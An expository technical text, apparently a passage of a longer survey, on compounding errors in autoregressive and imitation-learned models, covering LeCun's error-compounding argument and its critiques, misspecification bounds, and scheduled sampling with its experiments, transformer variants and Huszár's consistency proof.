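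In experiments by Foster and colleagues, cloned policies for a simulated walking robot and for the Atari game Beamrider lost no more reward on longer runs than on short ones, after rewards were scaled to keep the expert's average total fixed. But a small transformer that had to close open brackets in the right order got worse as the strings got longer. They attribute this to the expert network, which had to be more complex for longer strings. Some apparent compounding error may therefore arise because longer tasks are harder to learn.

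### When no available model matches the data

The condition that $\Pi$ contains the expert is probably the hardest to meet. In the Mario experiment, a linear classifier working from image features imitated a planner with full access to the game's internal state, so no setting of its weights could have reproduced the planner exactly. Similarly, a small language model cannot match all human text or copy a much larger model perfectly.

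Rohatgi and colleagues study this situation, called misspecification. They compare distributions over whole sequences using the squared Hellinger distance, which, unlike KL divergence, never exceeds 2. They show that if the best model in $\Pi$ is at squared distance $d^2$ from the real distribution, next-token training can produce a model whose squared distance is of order $\min(1,d^2T)$, even with unlimited data.

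Log loss can favor the wrong model. For example, model A might be perfect on 9,999 documents in 10,000 but incur an extra 5 units of log loss per token on the remaining one, for an average excess of 0.0005 per token. If model B is slightly wrong everywhere, with an average excess of 0.0004, training selects B. B's small errors add up with length, so over 1,000 tokens the KL divergence from real text to B reaches 0.4, whereas A's output is faulty only once in 10,000 documents. This can happen even if none of B's errors causes another.

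Changing the loss used at each step does not always fix this. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any method that sums a separate loss for each step can do worse than the best available model by a factor of order $T$ in squared distance. In the example behind the proof, however, the best model's squared distance is only $2^{-T}$, which stays negligible after multiplication by $T$. They leave open whether the same barrier exists for errors of a realistic size. A method that compares candidate models on whole sequences avoids the factor of $T$, but it takes too much computation to run on large classes of models. They also show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can entirely remove the dependence on length, even for a simple linear class.

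Ordinary log loss does well if some model in the class is close to the data by a stricter measure, one that heavily penalizes very low probabilities for things that really occur. In the example, A fails by this measure. A large language model that gives reasonable probability to nearly everything people write may come close to passing, so these results are more worrying for small models and for student models that imitate much larger ones.

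### Continuous actions

The bounds so far count each action as right or wrong, which makes sense for tokens but not for steering angles. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner with $n$ examples can estimate a certain kind of smooth rule to within about $1/n$ and still have no chance of matching it exactly. The error rate $\varepsilon$ is then 1, and a bound of $T^2\varepsilon$ exceeds the largest total loss possible on the task.

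Measuring the size of the errors instead does not rescue cloning. Simchowitz and colleagues consider stable systems, in which the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially fast, both when nobody acts and when the expert is in control. Let $\varepsilon_n$ be the error that a good learner can reach on the expert's states with $n$ demonstrations. For some of these systems, any smooth deterministic policy that learns only from the demonstrations has, in the worst case, an execution error of at least

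$$C\,\min\big(1.05^{T}\varepsilon_n,\;c\big),$$

where $C$ and $c$ do not depend on $T$. Since $1.05^{100}$ is about 131, an error of 0.001 on the expert's states could become 0.13 after 100 steps, leaving $C$ aside.

Errors can explode even in a system that settles down when left alone. The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilize the other, and the learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which system it is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would fail to imitate either expert. Any smooth policy the learner adopts instead destabilizes one of the two systems, where small errors then compound. In a simulation of such a system, ordinary cloning drifted steadily further off course. Random actions did worse at first, but their errors did not build up, and they eventually did better than every trained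 policy.

This particular construction no longer works if the policy commits to a short sequence of actions before observing the state again, or if it chooses actions randomly in a way that depends on the state. Both techniques reduced the drift in simulations. Plain cloning can also succeed if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states and the expert keeps the system stable. However, if the system may be unstable on its own, no method that learns only from demonstrations can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case.

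The rate of 1.05 per step comes from a system built to be difficult. Foster and colleagues' walking robot also has continuous actions, but its losses did not grow with length. Forecasts of temperature or wind are also real numbers, so the stability of the rollout matters more for them than how many steps are right or wrong.

### LeCun's argument

The best-known claim about errors and length comes from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. Let $e$ be the probability that a generated token takes the output outside the set of correct answers. Then the probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is

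$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^n.$$

LeCun's slide included the qualification "assuming independence of errors", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that he called this a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. In 2026 he still regarded large language models as essentially a dead end, according to Brown University (2026), though the argument described there is about the kinds of data that models need to learn from.

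Write $p=1-e$ for the chance of getting a token right, and let $s$ be the success rate that a user requires. Setting $p^n=s$ and taking logarithms gives the longest output that meets the requirement:

$$n=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Chance of getting each token right | Length with a 50% chance of no error | Length with a 90% chance of no error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 10 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 105 |
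| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 1,054 |

For small $e$ and $s=0.5$, the length is about $0.69/e$, so halving the error rate doubles the length. Razied, a commenter quoted in the 2023 LessWrong forum post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, considers this a small gain from what would be an outstanding improvement in the error rate. But by the same formula, usable lengths grow exponentially if error rates keep falling by a constant factor each year.

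Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and notes that it assumes errors are independent, their probability is constant, and the model never recovers from one.

Independence matters less than the debate suggests. Let $e_t$ be the probability of an error at step $t$ given that everything before it was correct. By the chain rule, the probability of no error at all is exactly

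$$\prod_{t=1}^{n}(1-e_t),$$

however strongly the errors depend on one another. If $e_t$ never falls below some fixed positive number, this product shrinks at least exponentially. It also depends only on how the model behaves after correct histories, so it contains no exposure bias. In the 100-step example with $\varepsilon=0.001$, about 90 percent of runs contain no error whether or not the policy can repair one. Exposure bias affects what happens in the other 10 percent.

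The assumption of a constant error rate is easier to attack. If $e_t$ falls in proportion to $1/t$, the product declines as a power of the length instead. With $e_t=0.1/t$, going from 100 tokens to 10,000 cuts the chance of an error-free output by only about 37 percent. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue for something like this by dividing tokens into $k$ key ones, which depend on distant context or on knowledge, and $n-k$ others:

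$$P(\text{correct})\approx(1-e_{\text{key}})^{k}\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

They cite a measurement that about 9 percent of tokens in natural text depend on distant context, and they expect the error rate on the other tokens to approach zero as context accumulates. If they are right, and the error rate on the context-dependent "key tokens" is 1 percent, a 1,000-token output with 90 key tokens would be entirely correct about 40 percent of the time. With a 1 percent error rate on every token, it would be entirely correct 0.004 percent of the time.

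That is a large improvement, but the decline is still exponential if key tokens remain 9 percent of the text. It is slower than exponential only if $k$ grows more slowly than $n$. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize that it does, but elsewhere in the paper they describe the share of key tokens as stable, which would make $k$ grow in proportion to $n$. They acknowledge that nobody has measured all the quantities in their formula together on one benchmark.

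Their follow-up, *The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026), drops the independence assumption and uses conditional probabilities like the $e_t$ above. It argues that in published tests where accuracy falls steeply, the decline follows the structure of the task, such as the number of facts to combine, more closely than the number of tokens. It also concedes that reliability remains hard to achieve when the number of difficult decisions grows with the task. LeCun's formula may still be roughly right for those tasks if $n$ counts difficult decisions.

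The assumption that errors are permanent seems to me the weakest of the three. In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter whom Arbuzov and colleagues identify as the writer Gwern points out that a model reasoning step by step can reach a wrong answer and then correct it. The chance that the text contains no mistakes still falls with every token, but the chance that the final answer is right can rise. Which of the two matters depends on the use. A corrected mistake may not matter to someone who reads only the final answer, but it does matter if a program has already sent a payment because of it.

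Miranda proposes to replace permanent errors with a two-state model, in which the output goes off track with probability $e$ per step and returns with probability $r$. Starting on track, the probability of being on track after $n$ steps is

$$\frac{r}{e+r}+\frac{e}{e+r}\,(1-e-r)^n.$$

With $r=0$, this is LeCun's formula. With any positive $r$, the probability of being on track levels off at $r/(e+r)$ instead of falling to zero. For 100 steps with $e=0.001$ and $r=0.1$, the expected number of steps off track is about 0.9, compared with 0.1 if errors are repaired immediately and 4.9 if they are never repaired. Kääriäinen's example has $r=e$, so recovery is as rare as error. Miranda suggests that an external checker, such as a program that verifies each step of a mathematical proof, could raise $r$ by letting the system go back and try again, but has not yet tested the model against data.

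Razied defends LeCun with an argument that does not rely on $(1-e)^n$. If a model's distribution differs from that of human text by a fixed amount per token, then as a generated text gets longer, its probability under the human distribution falls exponentially relative to that of a typical human text. The model then has to continue from texts unlike any it has trained on. The effect can also go the other way, since a program that always picks likely words can produce text that is more probable than typical human writing. The post's author replies that small differences between any two long processes multiply in this way. For example, one person's writing would be very improbable as a sample of another's, even though both can make sense throughout.

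Razied's remedy would be a huge dataset of models' mistakes followed by corrections, which is DAgger's third step applied to language. Ordinary text already contains some of this material. A later comment in *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* predicts that grammar will stay correct at any length, because the internet has many small slips followed by correct text. Scientific papers should be much harder to sustain, since researchers usually remove their wrong turns before publishing.

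## Scheduled sampling, step by step

Scheduled sampling gradually replaces true tokens with the model's own predictions during training. This trains the model on histories that contain its own mistakes, without anyone having to write corrections. Samy Bengio, Oriol Vinyals, Navdeep Jaitly and Noam Shazeer, all at Google, introduced it in 2015 in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*.

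### The algorithm

For a recurrent network that writes captions for images, a training update works like this:

1. Look up $\epsilon_i$, the probability of using a true token at update $i$.
2. Give the network an image and compute its probabilities for the first word of the caption.
3. Add to the loss $-\log$ of the probability that the network gave to the true word at this position.
4. Flip a coin that lands heads with probability $\epsilon_i$. On heads, the next input is the true word. On tails, it is a word drawn from the network's probabilities, or simply the most probable word.
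5. Compute the probabilities for the next position and go back to step 3, until the reference caption ends.
6. Adjust the parameters to reduce the total loss, treating every input chosen in step 4 as fixed.

If $\epsilon_i=1$, this is teacher forcing. If $\epsilon_i=0$, the network trains entirely on its own rollouts.

The target in step 3 is always the true word, whatever came before it. Suppose the training text is "So long and thanks for all the fish", and the coin flip replaces "all" with the network's choice, "that". The next target is still "the", so the update makes "So long and thanks for that the" more probable. In DAgger, an expert would supply the word that should follow "that". Reusing the recorded word avoids the need for an expert, but it also causes the inconsistency Huszár identified.

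Step 6 leaves out part of the gradient, the vector of slopes that the training program uses to adjust each parameter. The parameters affect the loss both through the predictions after each history and through which words end up in the history. Scheduled sampling accounts only for the predictions, so the network gets no signal to avoid words that are hard to continue from. Bengio and colleagues left the missing part to future work.

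Flipping a coin for every token keeps the self-generated stretches short. They average two tokens when $\epsilon_i=0.5$ and ten when $\epsilon_i=0.1$. Bengio and colleagues also tried flipping one coin per caption, so that the inputs were either all true or all self-generated. The results were about as poor as when they never used true inputs. They suggest this was probably because consecutive errors amplified one another early in training.

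SEARN, a forerunner of scheduled sampling described in *Search-based Structured Prediction* (Daumé, Langford and Marcu, 2009), starts with a policy that follows the correct labels and gradually replaces it with learned ones. Each round runs the current policy, estimates the loss that would follow from every possible choice at the states it reaches, and trains a new classifier on those estimates. In their reply to the conference reviews of *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bengio and colleagues said these rounds were impractical because a single captioning network took about a week to train.

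### Choosing a schedule

An untrained network's predictions are close to random, so $\epsilon_i$ should start high. Bengio and colleagues suggest three ways to lower it:

$$\text{linear: }\epsilon_i=\max(\epsilon_{\min},\,k-ci)\qquad \text{exponential: }\epsilon_i=k^i\qquad \text{inverse sigmoid: }\epsilon_i=\frac{k}{k+\exp(i/k)}$$

The constant $k$ has a different role in each schedule. In the linear schedule, $k$ is the starting value, $c$ is the slope, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ is the smallest share of true tokens allowed. The exponential schedule needs $k<1$, and the inverse sigmoid needs $k\ge1$.

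With $k=1000$, the inverse sigmoid starts at 1000/1001, or about 0.999. It reaches one half when $\exp(i/k)=k$, at $i=k\ln k$, or about update 6,900. The table compares it with two other schedules that reach one half at about the same time.

| Update | Linear ($k=1$, $c=0.00007$) | Exponential ($k=0.9999$) | Inverse sigmoid ($k=1000$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.997 |
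| 3,000 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| 5,000 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| 7,000 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 10,000 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

Under the inverse sigmoid schedule, the network trains with nearly pure teacher forcing for several thousand updates, then makes most of the shift to its own predictions over another few thousand. Doubling $k$ to 2,000 moves the halfway point to about update 15,200 and makes the shift half as steep.

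The right speed depends on the task, and a schedule that is slightly too fast can lose the whole benefit. In their reply to the reviewers, Bengio and colleagues reported that as they made the schedule faster, captioning scores on CIDEr, which measures overlap with human captions, rose from 89.5 to 90.0, 90.1, 90.7 and 92.1, then dropped to 89.6. Training often never converged if $\epsilon_i$ was low from the start. *Predicting Through Generation* (2025) found a similar pattern when fine-tuning a language model on arithmetic word problems. A transition over 1,000 steps worked best, while 50 or 100 steps made predictions unstable and 7,000 left the model too dependent on true tokens.

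### The 2015 experiments

For captioning, Bengio and colleagues used MSCOCO, a collection of photographs with five human captions each. Using an inverse sigmoid schedule, they trained a recurrent network on 75,000 images and tested it on another 5,000. The three scores measure overlap with the human captions in different ways, and higher is better for each.

| Training method | BLEU-4 | METEOR | CIDEr |
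|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 28.8 | 24.2 | 89.5 |
| Teacher forcing with dropout | 28.1 | 23.9 | 87.0 |
| Scheduled sampling | 30.6 | 24.3 | 92.1 |
| Same schedule, uniform random words | 29.2 | 24.2 | 90.9 |
| Always the network's own words | 11.2 | 15.7 | 49.7 |

Scheduled sampling improved BLEU-4 by 1.8 points but METEOR by only 0.1. It also contributed to the winning entry in the 2015 MSCOCO captioning challenge. According to *Show and Tell* (2016), a retrospective on that challenge, the entry combined five networks trained with scheduled sampling and ten whose image-processing part had received further training. The win is therefore weak evidence for scheduled sampling on its own.

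In the parsing experiment, the network turned sentences into grammatical trees, written as sequences of symbols. Scheduled sampling raised F1, a score for how well the predicted phrases match the correct ones, from 86.54 to 88.08. Dropout, a standard regularizer that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, alone raised it to 87.0, and the two together gave 88.68. The gain from scheduled sampling is surprisingly large, given that the network made few mistakes to practice on. Its perplexity was about 1.1, meaning it typically gave the correct symbol a probability of 0.91, so most of the symbols it sampled late in training would have been correct anyway. With only 40,000 training sentences, overfitting was also a problem, and Bengio and colleagues say they cannot tell whether scheduled sampling reduced overfitting or the mismatch between training and use.

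In the speech experiment, a network assigned one of 180 sound labels to each short slice of a recording, using the audio and the previous slice's label. Recordings averaged 304 slices. The schedules were linear over ten passes through the data, and each figure is an average over three networks. The middle column gives the error rate on validation data when the network received the true previous labels. The last column gives the error rate on test data when it used its own.

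| Share of true labels in training | Error with true history (%) | Error with own history (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% throughout (teacher forcing) | 15.0 | 46.0 |
| 90% falling to 50% | 19.8 | 42.0 |
| 50% falling to 0% | 34.1 | 35.0 |
| 25% falling to 0% | 34.3 | 34.5 |
| 0% throughout | 34.6 | 35.8 |

Teacher forcing left a gap of 31 points between the two conditions, and the best schedule almost eliminated it. Only 11.5 points of that reduction came from better performance in use, while the other 19.3 came from worse predictions after true histories. Bengio and colleagues explain that neighboring slices usually share a label, so a teacher-forced network can do well by relying on the previous label and neglecting the audio. A network trained only on its own predicted labels learns to use the audio and largely ignores the labels. This works well here because the audio contains most of the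 answer, but a language model that ignored its previous words would have much less information to predict from.

### Practice or regularization?

Replacing some inputs at random can also regularize a network, which could explain the gains without exposure bias. At a reviewer's request, Bengio and colleagues added a control to the captioning experiment. It drew the replacement words at random from the dictionary, so they were unrelated to the network's own mistakes.

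The control achieved 0.4 of the 1.8-point gain in BLEU-4 and 1.4 of the 2.6-point gain in CIDEr. Bengio and colleagues conclude that scheduled sampling is more than a simple form of regularization. Using the network's own words scored higher than the control on both metrics, but noise alone produced more than half of the CIDEr gain. The paper doesn't report the spread across repeated training runs for captioning, so the remaining 1.2 CIDEr points could partly be luck.

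Uniform noise is also a crude substitute for the network's own mistakes. A word drawn at random from a dictionary of 8,857 is nearly always absurd, while the network's mistakes tend to be plausible. A fairer control would use plausible wrong words from another source, such as a different model. The noise might also reduce exposure bias itself, by making the network less dependent on the previous word. However, dropout lowered all three captioning scores, which is evidence against the idea that the baseline simply needed more regularization.

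In *Soft Teacher Forcing*, Fahes, Schmid and Arnab (2026) fine-tuned Gemma2-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Accuracy was 44.7 percent with teacher forcing and 46.4 percent with scheduled sampling. Adding random noise to the inputs gave 45.6 percent at the best of seven noise levels. Each method's results varied by about one point between runs, so the 0.8-point gap between scheduled sampling and noise is too small to show that scheduled sampling works better.

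### Making it work for transformers

Scheduled sampling added almost no training time in 2015, because recurrent networks process a sequence one step at a time anyway. Transformers normally train on all positions at once, but scheduled sampling prevents this because the fifth input, for example, may be a prediction that depends on the mixture of true and predicted tokens in the first four. In one test in *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (Duckworth, Neelakantan and colleagues, 2019), a small transformer completed 47 training steps per second with teacher forcing and 0.13 with the original scheduled sampling algorithm, about 360 times fewer.

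*Scheduled Sampling for Transformers* (Mihaylova and Martins, 2019) avoids this by running the part of the model that generates the output twice. The first pass takes the true tokens as input and produces a prediction at every position. The training program then randomly chooses either the true token or the prediction at each position. The second pass takes this mixed sequence as input, and the loss compares its outputs with the true tokens. Both passes use the same parameters, and each processes all positions in parallel.

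However, the shortcut produces some histories that are less coherent than real rollouts. Every prediction in the first pass follows a true history, so neighboring predictions may not fit together. In the running example, the model may predict "that" after "So long and thanks for", and "the" after "So long and thanks for all". If both predictions enter the mixture, the history becomes "So long and thanks for that the", which the model would seldom write on its own.

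Mihaylova and Martins tested several versions on translation into English. The most literal one, which inserted the single most probable token, did very badly. The others inserted an average of the embeddings of several tokens (the lists of numbers that represent them inside the model), weighted by the tokens' scores. The table shows BLEU on the test sets.

| Training method | German to English | Japanese to English |
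|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 29.62 | 19.46 |
| Most probable token | 20.57 | 15.13 |
| Blend of the top five tokens | 29.42 | 20.24 |
| Best blend with added random noise | 29.58 | 20.87 |

The blends roughly matched teacher forcing for German and beat it by up to 1.4 points for Japanese. It is hard to credit the Japanese gains to a closer match between training and use, because a model never receives a blend of words when it translates, and the version with realistic inputs lost 9 points for German. Mihaylova and Martins also tried including the gradient through the first pass, the part that the 2015 method had left out, but every version of this scored below teacher forcing. They suspect that training needed a longer initial period with true tokens.

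Duckworth and colleagues repeat the prediction and mixing several times before computing the loss. Each pass predicts every token again from the mixture that the previous pass produced, so later predictions can depend on earlier replacements. They prove that if the program always uses predictions instead of true tokens and makes at least as many passes as there are tokens, the resulting histories have exactly the same distribution as the model's own samples. The first pass determines the first token, the second determines the second token given the first, and so on.

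They mostly used one pass with half the tokens replaced, which ran at 35 steps per second in a speed test on a dialogue-response model. Mean BLEU over five runs rose from 14.11 with teacher forcing to 14.55, and the best setting reached 14.73. In the abstract they claim a gain of 1.6 points, but the largest difference between the reported means is about 0.6. Ten passes also gave 14.55. If the benefit came from practice on realistic rollouts, extra passes should have increased it. However, half the tokens are still the true ones, so even ten passes produce only short self-generated stretches.

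Results on larger tasks were mixed:

| Task | Measure | Teacher forcing | Parallel scheduled sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Wikipedia articles from sources, 60 million parameters | ROUGE-2 (higher is better) | 24.74 | 25.19 |
| Same task, 210 million parameters | ROUGE-2 | 30.98 | 30.35 |
| Generating small images | FID (lower is better) | 52.39 | 41.47 |
| English-to-German translation | BLEU (higher is better) | 28.74 | 28.57 |

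ROUGE-2 counts word pairs shared with a reference text, and FID measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones. The article scores come from beam search, which keeps several candidate texts at each step. When the program always took the most probable token, scheduled sampling improved the smaller model's score by 1.9 points and the larger model's by 0.2. Duckworth and colleagues suggest that translation did not benefit because its outputs are much shorter. Length cannot explain why the larger article-writing model gained less than the smaller one, since it worked with texts up to three times as long.

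By 2021, the two-pass approach was common in translation research, according to *Mixed Cross Entropy Loss for Neural Machine Translation* (2021). Later variants changed where the model's predictions replaced the true tokens. *Confidence-Aware Scheduled Sampling for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) based this choice on the model's confidence, and *Scheduled Sampling Based on Decoding Steps for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) based it on the position in the output.

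### Use in 2025 and 2026

Teacher forcing remains the most popular way to train large language models, according to *Controllable AI* (2026). In *Bridging the Training-Inference Gap in LLMs by Leveraging Self-Generated Tokens*, Cen, Liu and colleagues (2024) say a practical reason scheduled sampling has not caught on is that large models train on many processors at once, and constantly switching between training and generating leaves much of that hardware idle. They instead generate the mixed sequences in bulk between rounds of training, replacing each token with 20 percent probability, and train on both the mixed and the original data. They report better results on summarization and question answering.

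Fahes and colleagues write that scheduled sampling has improved results only marginally and occasionally, and their own tests fit that description. Besides the small gain on GSM8K, the two-pass version raised accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 14.4 to 15.0 percent and left accuracy on MathQA at about 59.8 percent. Their own method, which blends each true token with the model's prediction in random proportions, did better on all three benchmarks. But they took the scheduled-sampling settings from Mihaylova and Martins's work on translation, and a schedule tuned for math might have narrowed the difference.

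Some methods also mix tokens from two sources in distillation, where a small student model learns from a larger teacher. In one approach, the student generates text and the teacher replaces tokens to which it assigns low probability. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking When It Strays*, argue that these replacements remove the mistakes the student needs to train on. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) instead leaves the student's text intact and has the teacher supply a target at every position. It cites scheduled sampling as an earlier remedy for the same problem.

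Results in speech synthesis are more encouraging. Speech models may need 50 to 100 tokens for each second of sound, so even a short recording is a long sequence. In *Bridging the gap between training and inference in LM-based TTS models*, Zhang, Mu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned CosyVoice2 with several passes per update, keeping the first few speech tokens true. The word error rate, which measures intelligibility, was 4.21 percent on the LibriSpeech test set, down from 6.23 percent with ordinary fine-tuning. On a second test set, with clips shorter than ten seconds, it fell only from 4.83 to 4.64 percent. We would expect a larger gain on longer speech if the method reduced accumulated errors, but the two test sets also differ in other ways. Training took 1.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning.

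Training on self-generated histories can also make a model worse. *S²LMR* (2026) describes a system that searches long documents for evidence in several steps, each depending on what earlier steps found. Training the system on its own earlier choices made little difference at the training document length, but made accuracy fall faster as documents got longer, so the final system uses teacher forcing.

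Forecasting models for physical systems still use scheduled sampling, often in modified forms. *Universal Transient Stability Analysis* (2025) adds it as a final training stage for a power-grid model, using the examples with the largest errors and lowering the share of true inputs linearly from 1 to 0. *SMORE* (2026), which models physical equations, restarts its training rollouts from the true state at random times. *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026) gives a transformer a window of past values and replaces only the most recent set with the model's own prediction, with a probability that rises to 0.5. It keeps the version of the model with the lowest one-step error on true histories, which may not be the one with the best rollouts.

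## What scheduled sampling converges to

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, teacher forcing recovers the true distribution, but scheduled sampling generally does not. Huszár proved this for sequences of two symbols. Scheduled sampling fails because it changes the history the model receives but keeps the next symbol from the original sequence as the target.

### The proof for two symbols

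Let $P$ be the true distribution of pairs $(x_1,x_2)$ and $Q$ the model's. As before, $\epsilon$ is the probability that the model receives the true $x_1$ when it predicts $x_2$. The first symbol has no history, so its loss is the same as in teacher forcing.

With probability $\epsilon$, the model receives the true first symbol $z$, and its target comes from $P(x_2\mid x_1=z)$. With probability $1-\epsilon$, it receives a symbol $z$ that it drew itself, but the target is still the second symbol of the recorded pair. Because the model drew $z$ independently of that pair, the target then follows $P(x_2)$, the overall distribution of second symbols.

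Apart from a constant that the model cannot affect, the objective is therefore

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P(x_1)\|Q(x_1)\big)+\epsilon\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(x_2\mid z)\|Q(x_2\mid z)\big)\Big]+(1-\epsilon)\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(x_2)\|Q(x_2\mid z)\big)\Big].$$

The middle term is smallest when the model has the true conditional probabilities, and the last when it ignores $z$ altogether. The algorithm treats sampled inputs as fixed, so only the first term trains $Q(x_1)$, which converges to $P(x_1)$. The best compromise for the second symbol is then

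$$Q^*(x_2\mid z)=\epsilon\,P(x_2\mid z)+(1-\epsilon)\,P(x_2).$$

This matches the truth only if $\epsilon=1$ or if $x_2$ does not depend on $x_1$.

Suppose that $x_1$ is a fair coin toss and $x_2$ always repeats it. With $\epsilon=0.25$, consider 800 updates in which the model receives heads as the first symbol. In about 200 of them, heads is the true first symbol, so the target is heads. In the other 600, the model drew heads itself, and the recorded pair is equally likely to be two heads or two tails, so the target is heads in about 300. The target is therefore heads in about 500 of the 800 updates, and the model learns to predict heads with probability 0.625. In general, the learned probability that $x_2=x_1$ is $\epsilon+(1-\epsilon)/2$.

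| Share of true first symbols ($\epsilon$) | Learned probability that $x_2=x_1$ |
|---|---|
| 1 (teacher forcing) | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 0.625 |
| 0 | 0.5 |

At $\epsilon=0$ the dependence disappears, and half of the generated pairs never occur in the data. Teacher forcing would have produced a perfect model here, with no mistakes to recover from.

For longer sequences, Huszár argues that scheduled sampling pushes a model toward memorizing which symbols are common at each position. In the extreme case, a recurrent network would use its internal state only to count how many words it had written. Because it would ignore which words those were, a wrong word couldn't mislead it, but it would have no way to make its words fit together. The proof assumes that the replacement symbols are drawn at random. Huszár finds the version that uses the most probable symbol harder to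 analyze, but expects it to behave similarly.

Training on the model's own histories would avoid this problem if the target after a sampled $z$ came from $P(x_2\mid z)$, because the true distribution would then minimize the last term too. DAgger gets such targets from its expert. In distillation, the teacher model can supply them, and the loss in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) compares teacher and student after the same history.

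### Targets that no longer fit

In individual sentences, the same fault shows up as misaligned targets. In an example from Ranzato and colleagues, the reference is "I took a long walk". If the model has written "I took a walk" so far, the next target is the reference's fifth word, "walk", so training makes "I took a walk walk" more probable.

The blog post *A Dagger by Any Other Name* (2016) describes a similar case, in which a model omits "little" from "The little bird flew into the mailbox" and then has to predict "bird" twice. Its author was surprised that this problem had not spoiled the 2015 paper's experiments and that the paper did not mention it.

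One reason may be that the self-generated stretches were short. *Professor Forcing* (2016) points out that the recorded target becomes doubtful mainly after several generated tokens in a row. Misalignment also does not arise in some tasks, such as the 2015 speech experiment, where the correct label for each slice of audio did not depend on earlier guesses.

### Why it can help anyway

*Professor Forcing* accepts Huszár's proof, but notes that scheduled sampling did make generated sequences more robust, which suggests that teacher forcing leaves a problem unsolved. Huszár guesses that training stopped before it converged, and that the resulting model was better partly by coincidence.

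There is good evidence that the training schedule affects the result even when its endpoint is the same. Sabour, Chan and Norouzi (2018), in *Optimal Completion Distillation for Sequence Learning*, trained speech recognizers on recordings of people reading the Wall Street Journal. A network that received only its own outputs from the start got 12.1 percent of characters wrong, while one that moved gradually from true histories to its own got 3.8 percent wrong. Both ended training on only their own outputs ($\epsilon=0$), so they had the same final objective and should have performed alike if both had converged to its optimum.

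*Differentiable Sampling with Flexible Reference Word Order for Neural Machine Translation* (Xu, Niu and Carpuat, 2019) compared a gradual schedule with a constant one, starting from models already trained by teacher forcing. The constant schedule, which replaced half the true words throughout, lowered scores by at least 4 BLEU points on each of three translation tasks. The gradual schedule began with 91 percent true words and reached one half only at about the 23rd checkpoint, so much of its training was closer to teacher forcing. It changed scores by only +0.06, −0.08 and +0.38 points.

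Another reply is that the lost dependence matters less when the model has another source of information, such as a sentence to translate. A model trained at $\epsilon=0$ loses the dependence among its own words but can still learn how each word depends on the input. Suppose that in the coin example the model also receives a hint that is correct 90 percent of the time. At $\epsilon=0$ it outputs the hinted side with probability 0.9, independently for each symbol, so the two symbols match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, instead of 0.5 without the hint. If the hint were always correct, they would always match.

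A source sentence determines most of the translation's meaning, but not whether "yesterday" comes at the beginning or the end. A model that ignored the words it had already written might write "yesterday" twice or leave it out.

### What happens in translation

Korakakis and Vlachos (2021), in *Improving Scheduled Sampling with Elastic Weight Consolidation for Neural Machine Translation*, tested whether scheduled sampling makes models neglect their histories. They used layerwise relevance propagation, which works backward through a network and attributes each predicted word partly to the source sentence and partly to the words already generated, in shares that add up to 1.

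Korakakis and Vlachos gave translation models either their own output or fluent text unrelated to the source as the history. As the history grew longer, models trained by teacher forcing relied less on the source and more on the history, especially when the history was unrelated to the source. This shift was weaker in models trained with scheduled sampling. Korakakis and Vlachos take this as confirmation of Huszár's hypothesis, but they consider the effect useful in translation because the generated words may be wrong while the source stays the same.

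They also found a drawback. The table gives BLEU scores for transformers translating into English, first when they predict each word from their own previous words and then when they predict it from the true ones.

| Training method | German, own history | German, true history | Vietnamese, own history | Vietnamese, true history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 34.08 | 35.96 | 27.13 | 29.14 |
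| Scheduled sampling | 34.65 | 29.84 | 27.57 | 22.42 |
| Scheduled sampling with elastic weights | 35.19 | 33.17 | 28.16 | 26.05 |

For German, scheduled sampling gained about 0.6 points in normal use and lost about 6 when the history was correct. Part of that loss is harmless, because the true previous words also hint at the reference's choice of wording, and no model gets that hint in use. But neglect of the history cannot fully explain the loss, since a model that ignored its history would score the same in both columns, and this one scored almost 5 points lower with the true history than with its own predictions. Korakakis and Vlachos describe the loss as catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites an earlier ability.

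Their remedy, elastic weight consolidation, starts from the parameters $\theta^*$ that teacher forcing produced and penalizes changes to the important ones:

$$L(\theta)=L_{\mathrm{SS}}(\theta)+\lambda\sum_j F_j\,(\theta_j-\theta_j^*)^2$$

Here $L_{\mathrm{SS}}$ is the scheduled-sampling loss, $F_j$ estimates how sharply the loss on true histories would rise if parameter $j$ changed, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is small for parameters that have little effect on the loss on true histories, so training can still change them.

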